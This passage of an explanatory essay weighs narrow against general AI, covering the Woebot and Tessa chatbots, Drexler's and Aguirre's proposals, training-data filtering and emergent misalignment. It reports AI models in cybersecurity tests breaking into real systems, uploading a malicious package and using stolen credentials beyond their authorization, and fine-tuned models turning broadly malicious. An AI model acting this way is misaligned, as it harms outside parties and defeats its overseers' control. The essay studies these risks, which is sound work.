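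Fine-tuning adds another kind of upkeep. Suppose a hospital tunes a model on its own records and the model beats every general model available that year. Two years later, a general model may be better even if the hospital's medical knowledge is still current. To regain its lead, the hospital has to tune a newer model and repeat the tests. A tool that looks up documents is easier to update, because its owner can replace the language model and keep the document collection, although the new combination also needs testing.

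### Why Woebot closed

A good product can still disappear, as many early expert systems did. Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people recognize and change harmful patterns of thought. Its software could misinterpret what a user typed, but people had written its replies in advance, so it could not make up dangerous advice. The company shut the app down on June 30, 2025.

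Woebot's founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told STAT News that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She also wanted to use the new language models, but the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate them. Meanwhile, anyone could discuss their depression with a general chatbot whose developer had never applied to have it approved as a treatment.

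This is the founder's account, and founders may find it easier to blame a regulator than a lack of customers. If it is right, regulation put the more predictable product at a disadvantage, because a company that claims to treat an illness has to prove its product works, and a company selling a general-purpose chatbot can avoid that requirement by not making the claim. Woebot's scripts may also have seemed stilted to people used to ChatGPT, and more upkeep would not have solved that problem.

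### Does competition turn tools into agents?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted a more general problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Unlike a tool such as Google Maps, an agent acts by itself. Branwen's argument has three steps:

1. An agent is faster and cheaper, because nobody has to read and approve each of its decisions.
2. An agent can also become more intelligent. The methods that teach it to choose actions can teach it what to study, which sources to consult and how long to work on a problem.
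3. Organizations compete, so those that use agents will tend to win, and those that use tools will be tempted to remove the human step.

Evidence from medicine partly supports the first step. In a randomized trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans with and without help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with the model's help, but still worse than leading models alone, partly because they left out much of its good advice. A hospital that looked only at these scores might conclude that the doctor was the weaker part of the combination.

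The same trial also contains evidence against removing the doctor. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone, because each included something the other had missed. The trial covered only written plans, and somebody still has to examine the patient and notice what the referral letter left out.

The second step seems right within limits. A tool that searches the literature already has to choose what to look for, and it will probably give better answers if it can search again after a poor result. But this is a very limited kind of agency, and a company can allow it without letting the software prescribe drugs.

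There is still little evidence on the third step. TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence has added features for telehealth, coding and prescriptions, which take it beyond answering questions. Among its rivals, UpToDate has given its reference work a chatbot interface and OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to the Miami Herald. These products are becoming more alike, but none of this shows that doctors have stopped making the decisions.

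Branwen's argument is also about agents, and a narrow system can be an agent, such as a program that orders spare boiler parts without asking anyone. Competition could therefore remove human approval without replacing narrow systems. The threat to narrow systems in particular comes from general models that keep improving in every field at once, while the owner of each narrow tool must pay separately to improve it.

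So far, this has not driven out specialized companies. According to Palmer, investors value OpenEvidence at $12 billion, and it attracted doctors with free, ad-supported access. But OpenEvidence's success is better evidence for specialized products than for narrow models. DXplain has also lasted, but with its hospital's support.

### What regulation and liability protect

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software for clinicians from US medical device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. DXplain's developers designed it to show the findings behind each diagnosis, and OpenEvidence cites its sources. The exemption could not have covered Woebot, because it dealt directly with patients.

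The exemption depends on whether a tool explains its answers, not on how narrow it is, so a general model that cites its sources might also benefit. Palmer reports that the FDA does not regulate the clinical chatbots that doctors now use. This spares their makers the costs that Woebot faced, but it also leaves a carefully curated tool with no official approval to set it apart from a careless one.

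Liability works similarly. William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, said in a 2024 remark quoted by epocrates that whoever makes the clinical decision is responsible, whether they used ChatGPT, Google or anything else. This gives doctors a reason to keep the final decision and to prefer answers they can check. Doximity now has specialists review a sample of its AI's answers, and OpenEvidence grades the strength of the evidence behind each of its answers. But doctors are equally liable for following bad advice from a curated tool, so liability gives them a reason to choose one only if it is more reliable or easier to check.

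## Which risks a narrow system avoids, and whether it can be kept narrow

A doctor who picks a curated tool over a general model wants better answers. People who propose narrow AI as a safety strategy mostly worry about larger dangers, such as criminals using AI to build weapons or humanity losing control of AI. They disagree about what a system has to lack to be safe.

### How narrowness is supposed to help

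In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes limiting the task an AI system is given. He argues that intelligence alone doesn't make a system seek power. A system with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable, because these help with almost any open-ended goal. A system with a bounded task has no such reasons.

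Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superb translation system might need to know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person does, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. So the systems Drexler calls "services" do narrow tasks but can have very broad knowledge. He expects developers to build many services, including some that develop others, until together they can do anything people would want from a general agent. The translation system would have no means of improving itself, so developers could test a stable product before releasing it.

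Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes relying on "Tool AI" and keeping the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence off limits. In the separately published chapter on tools, he allows systems with two of these traits, though he thinks managing them will take major effort. People would have to make the key decisions, and any part that acts alone would need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually supply these guarantees. To stop companies from building the full combination, he proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems, with exemptions for more limited ones.

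*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, makes a more modest case for specialized models. It recommends them partly because they are cheap to run and can keep data on the owner's premises, but warns that they can be "brittle just outside" their field. It therefore proposes "bounded specialization," in which the owner defines the cases where the small model is trusted, sends the rest to a broader model or a person, and watches for changes in the incoming cases. Unlike Aguirre's plan, this one needs a general model or a human expert on call.

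Narrow systems may also be easier to check. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, suggest that narrow neural networks could be easier to understand and prove things about. Expert systems are even easier to check because anyone can read their rules.

### Wrong advice, and what happened to Tessa

Narrowness protects least against wrong advice. A program with only a few hundred rules can still contain a bad rule, and the hospital alerts that failed for years were extremely narrow. A narrow assistant can also become broader without its owner noticing, as the chatbot Tessa did.

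Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot with prewritten replies, to help prevent eating disorders in young women at risk. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) describes its first nine months, when 2,409 people sent it 52,129 comments. Many of the replies made sense only if the user was cheerful. When Tessa asked one woman what made her feel good about herself, she answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

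Seven members of the team read the transcripts every month and rewrote the replies that had gone wrong. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, and used software that classified the tone of a comment to choose between scripted replies. This upkeep took little work and was successful. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting eight one-hour meetings and the time to make the changes, and the team found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments.

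In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let a generative model write new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that offered Tessa to the public, says nobody told it about the change. Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered it. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot, and it gave her targets for losing weight and cutting calories. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

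The generative model may not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. In October 2022 another specialist had complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Although Tessa was supposed to be scripted, the people responsible for it disagree about where this text came from. According to Michigan Public, Cass's founder says it was scripted, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denies that the team wrote it.

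*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa's software for judging tone meant it was never truly rule-based. That software seems a weak explanation for Tessa's errors. The paper's example, the reply about great qualities, was a fixed script, and Chan and colleagues used the tone software to repair it. Scripted chatbots can also work in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among users of a rule-based chatbot, although a satisfaction survey can't rule out harm.

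The public was using a different version of Tessa from the one the research team had tested. A customer who buys a tool because it is narrow therefore needs the right to approve changes to it and a staff member who can judge them.

### Misuse

Narrowness gives much better protection against misuse. Nobody can get a fraudulent email or a weapon design out of the boiler program, however they phrase the request, because it lacks the knowledge and abilities needed to produce one. A general model can help many kinds of wrongdoers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations involving its Claude models that the company disrupted in roughly the eight months to August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

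A system's safety depends on its field as well as on how narrow it is. A program that only designs toxic molecules is very narrow but very dangerous. In the Keep The Future Human chapter, Aguirre counts this among the risks that remain with tools. Today, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to persuade a team of chemists to help, but a capable tool might replace them. He also expects people to strip the safeguards from any powerful model released for others to modify, so he wants strict limits on such releases.

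### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can do damage that neither its owner nor its user intended. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

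The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email address, so it looked for money to pay for a phone number to register one. When this failed, it found a free email service, opened an account with the main public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, because the company's name matched the fictional target's.

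When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, for being reckless and for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and it had deliberately run the tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. But an open connection doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions after British government testers had given it internet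 access on purpose.

A rule base does not have this risk. XCON could not have opened an email account, because it had no rule for doing so and an inference engine only applies the rules it is given. The worst it could do was configure a computer wrongly. A program that orders spare parts could do more harm, but only through the orders it places.

The incidents are a problem for Drexler's argument. The models had a bounded task, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond it. Mythos 5 still looked for money and credentials because these would help it finish, so limiting the task did not limit the means it used. In Drexler's defense, his translator finishes quickly, whereas these runs took 10 to 34 hours, and he also recommends restricting the resources and information that a service can reach. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. For a restricted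 general model, then, much of the protection comes from limits on access, and somebody has to keep checking that those limits work.

### Loss of human control

People could lose control of AI if systems that outperformed them in most fields also acted on their own. A rule base or a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins can contribute very little to this risk. As Michaud and colleagues point out, acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills. Loss of control is probably the risk that a really narrow system avoids most completely.

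The risk comes from other systems, and a hospital that installs a narrow assistant does not make any general model less capable. Aguirre therefore relies on computing caps and liability, and ultimately on international agreements. Whether governments would adopt and enforce these measures is a political question that can't be answered by showing that narrow tools are safe.

### Training a narrow model, or cutting down a broad one

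Many of today's narrow assistants are restricted general models, and instructions alone can fail to restrict them. Training a finished model to refuse certain requests isn't fully reliable either. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the argument that such training often suppresses an ability without removing it. A model that never acquired the ability would be safer.

The simplest way to get a narrow system would be to train it on a single task. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial puzzle. A small neural network is given a string of 64 ones and zeros and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. The puzzle has four easy versions, each using a different set of four positions, and a hard version using all 16.

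They trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. With the four easy versions mixed in, 27 out of 40 networks learned the hard version, typically within 200 million examples.

The hard version is difficult because a network that uses 15 of the right 16 positions does no better than chance, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4. A network that has learned the easy versions only has to combine its four answers, because the total is odd whenever an odd number of the four groups are odd.

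Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. So narrow training often works. But the result may help explain why the best systems for mathematics or programming in 2025 could also answer questions about Roman history and cooking.

Developers could instead start with a general model and delete what the task doesn't need. Researchers trained networks on two families of puzzles, then removed as many units as they could while keeping the skill for one family. A little more training could often bring back some of the other skill, because the two were entangled. An extra round of training that pushed unneeded connections toward zero solved this problem, at least in these tiny networks.

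Michaud and colleagues then cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialize it in Python code. Cutting and retraining it took much less data than training a model of similar quality and size from scratch. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model's Python skills are not all in one place. The smaller model was more efficient, but they did not test what else it could do, so there is no evidence that it was narrow.

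### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Removing one dangerous subject has gone better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models without biological knowledge relevant to weapons. They flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in the stricter version, dropped everything flagged, which was 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less of the unwanted biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on other subjects.

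The researchers also found it hard to teach the filtered models the missing material, even with 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). People can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and it was easier than an unfiltered model to train to refuse medical questions. Filtering worked better as the models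 grew, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny compared with the leading ones.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method, which concentrates knowledge of a subject in a set of parameters during training so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology while losing less other knowledge than data filtering did.

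O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when they gave it one. A curated assistant that searches documents can therefore regain whatever its developers left out, if the documents contain it. This can also be useful, and the researchers suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

All three studies produced a general model with a gap in it. To make a narrow model, developers would have to keep one subject and remove nearly everything else. The puzzle experiments suggest that removing the rest may sometimes damage the model's ability in the subject they want to keep. A gap in the right place may be enough to prevent misuse, but it does much less to prevent unintended actions or loss of control, which depend on general skills such as planning.

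### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model on one field can also change its behavior outside that field. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect "emergent misalignment."

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and looked for it in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then tested them with 44 questions on other subjects. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and this happened in every field. When asked for quick ways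 to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they call a "toxic persona." Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned copies. It seems that the model had learned about malicious characters in its original training, and that the bad advice made it more likely to imitate one.

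The details are somewhat reassuring for someone who maintains a curated assistant. The effect depended on how much of the training material was wrong, so a few outdated guidelines among hundreds of current ones would probably not cause it. When people had written the training answers, it appeared only if the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In the model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it fully.

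Somebody has to notice the misalignment first, however. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that other researchers have found the effect in several families of models, and that no method they tried could perfectly confine it to the field of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model can look fine on some questions and terrible on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how it would score afterwards, which might eventually help developers choose what to test. For now, the owner of a fine-tuned medical model should also test it on questions unrelated to medicine, which few owners of a narrow tool would think to do.

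### Can many narrow systems add up to a general one?

A collection of systems may be general even if each one stays narrow. Drexler intends the services he proposes to match general intelligence when combined, and he admits that the conditions for keeping such a collection from behaving like an agent need further study.

The collection can also fail when one program passes an error to the others. Suppose the heating firm connects its boiler program to one program that orders parts and another that sends bills. If a batch of faulty gauges reports low pressure, the boiler program books visits for leaks that don't exist, the ordering program buys extra seals for those visits, and the billing program charges the customers. All three programs have stayed within their fields. Twenty such programs would have 190 possible pairs, and as with XCON's rules, it would be hard to predict which programs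 would affect each other.

Aguirre replies, in the Keep The Future Human chapter, that people can monitor and understand a system made of separate parts better than a single opaque model. This seems right for a few programs that exchange simple messages, because the firm can log every order and require approval for large ones. The argument is weaker for a large collection of programs, and weaker still if a general model coordinates them, because that model would have the breadth the design was supposed to avoid.

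### What would people give up?

Keep The Future Human concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer without general AI, and calls this "a real cost." It argues for accepting the delay because the benefits will still be available later, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. Aguirre writes that almost everyone would still get to enjoy those benefits, but people who die of the diseases in the meantime would not.

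The disagreement is about whether waiting for general AI lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the delay. For a rough calculation, suppose that relying on narrow AI delays the benefits of general AI by D years, and that each year of delay does harm b. Suppose also that waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p, and that the catastrophe would do harm L. Waiting is then worthwhile if p × L is greater than b × D. If the catastrophe would be as bad as 1,000 years of delay and the wait is 10 years, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point.

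Waiting looks easy to justify on these numbers, but p could be very small if only one country waits. D is uncertain too. Drexler thinks services could provide nearly everything a general agent could, which would make the delay short. Michaud and colleagues report experiments that give some reason to doubt this, and they say it could be hard to build narrow systems as strong as general ones if intelligence is a single algorithm rather than a large set of separate skills.

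### Lapsed upkeep as a hazard

The history of expert systems best supports a different objection, that a narrow system becomes dangerous when nobody maintains it. An abandoned program does no harm if its owner switches it off, but one that keeps running, like the thyroid alert that failed unnoticed for more than three years, can harm the people who rely on it. A strategy of many narrow systems creates more places where this can happen.

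Defenders of narrow AI can answer that such harm is limited. An outdated alert affects patients who take one drug, and a programmer can fix it in a day. Losing control of AI might affect everyone and be impossible to reverse, so a society could reasonably accept many small failures to avoid it. This is a good argument for a government choosing between kinds of AI, but it is little help to a hospital deciding whether to install a tool it may not be able to maintain. The small failures harm the hospital's own patients, and its choice barely changes the larger risk.

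*RADE* would help the hospital more. It recommends watching for changes in the incoming cases and judging a system by its rare severe errors as well as its average accuracy. But the monitoring itself needs upkeep, and the plan works only if someone is available to take the cases the narrow system can't handle. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported that NEDA took its chatbot, Tessa, offline less than a week after announcing plans to replace its helpline staff with it. NEDA later said it had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection, but it was closing the helpline anyway.
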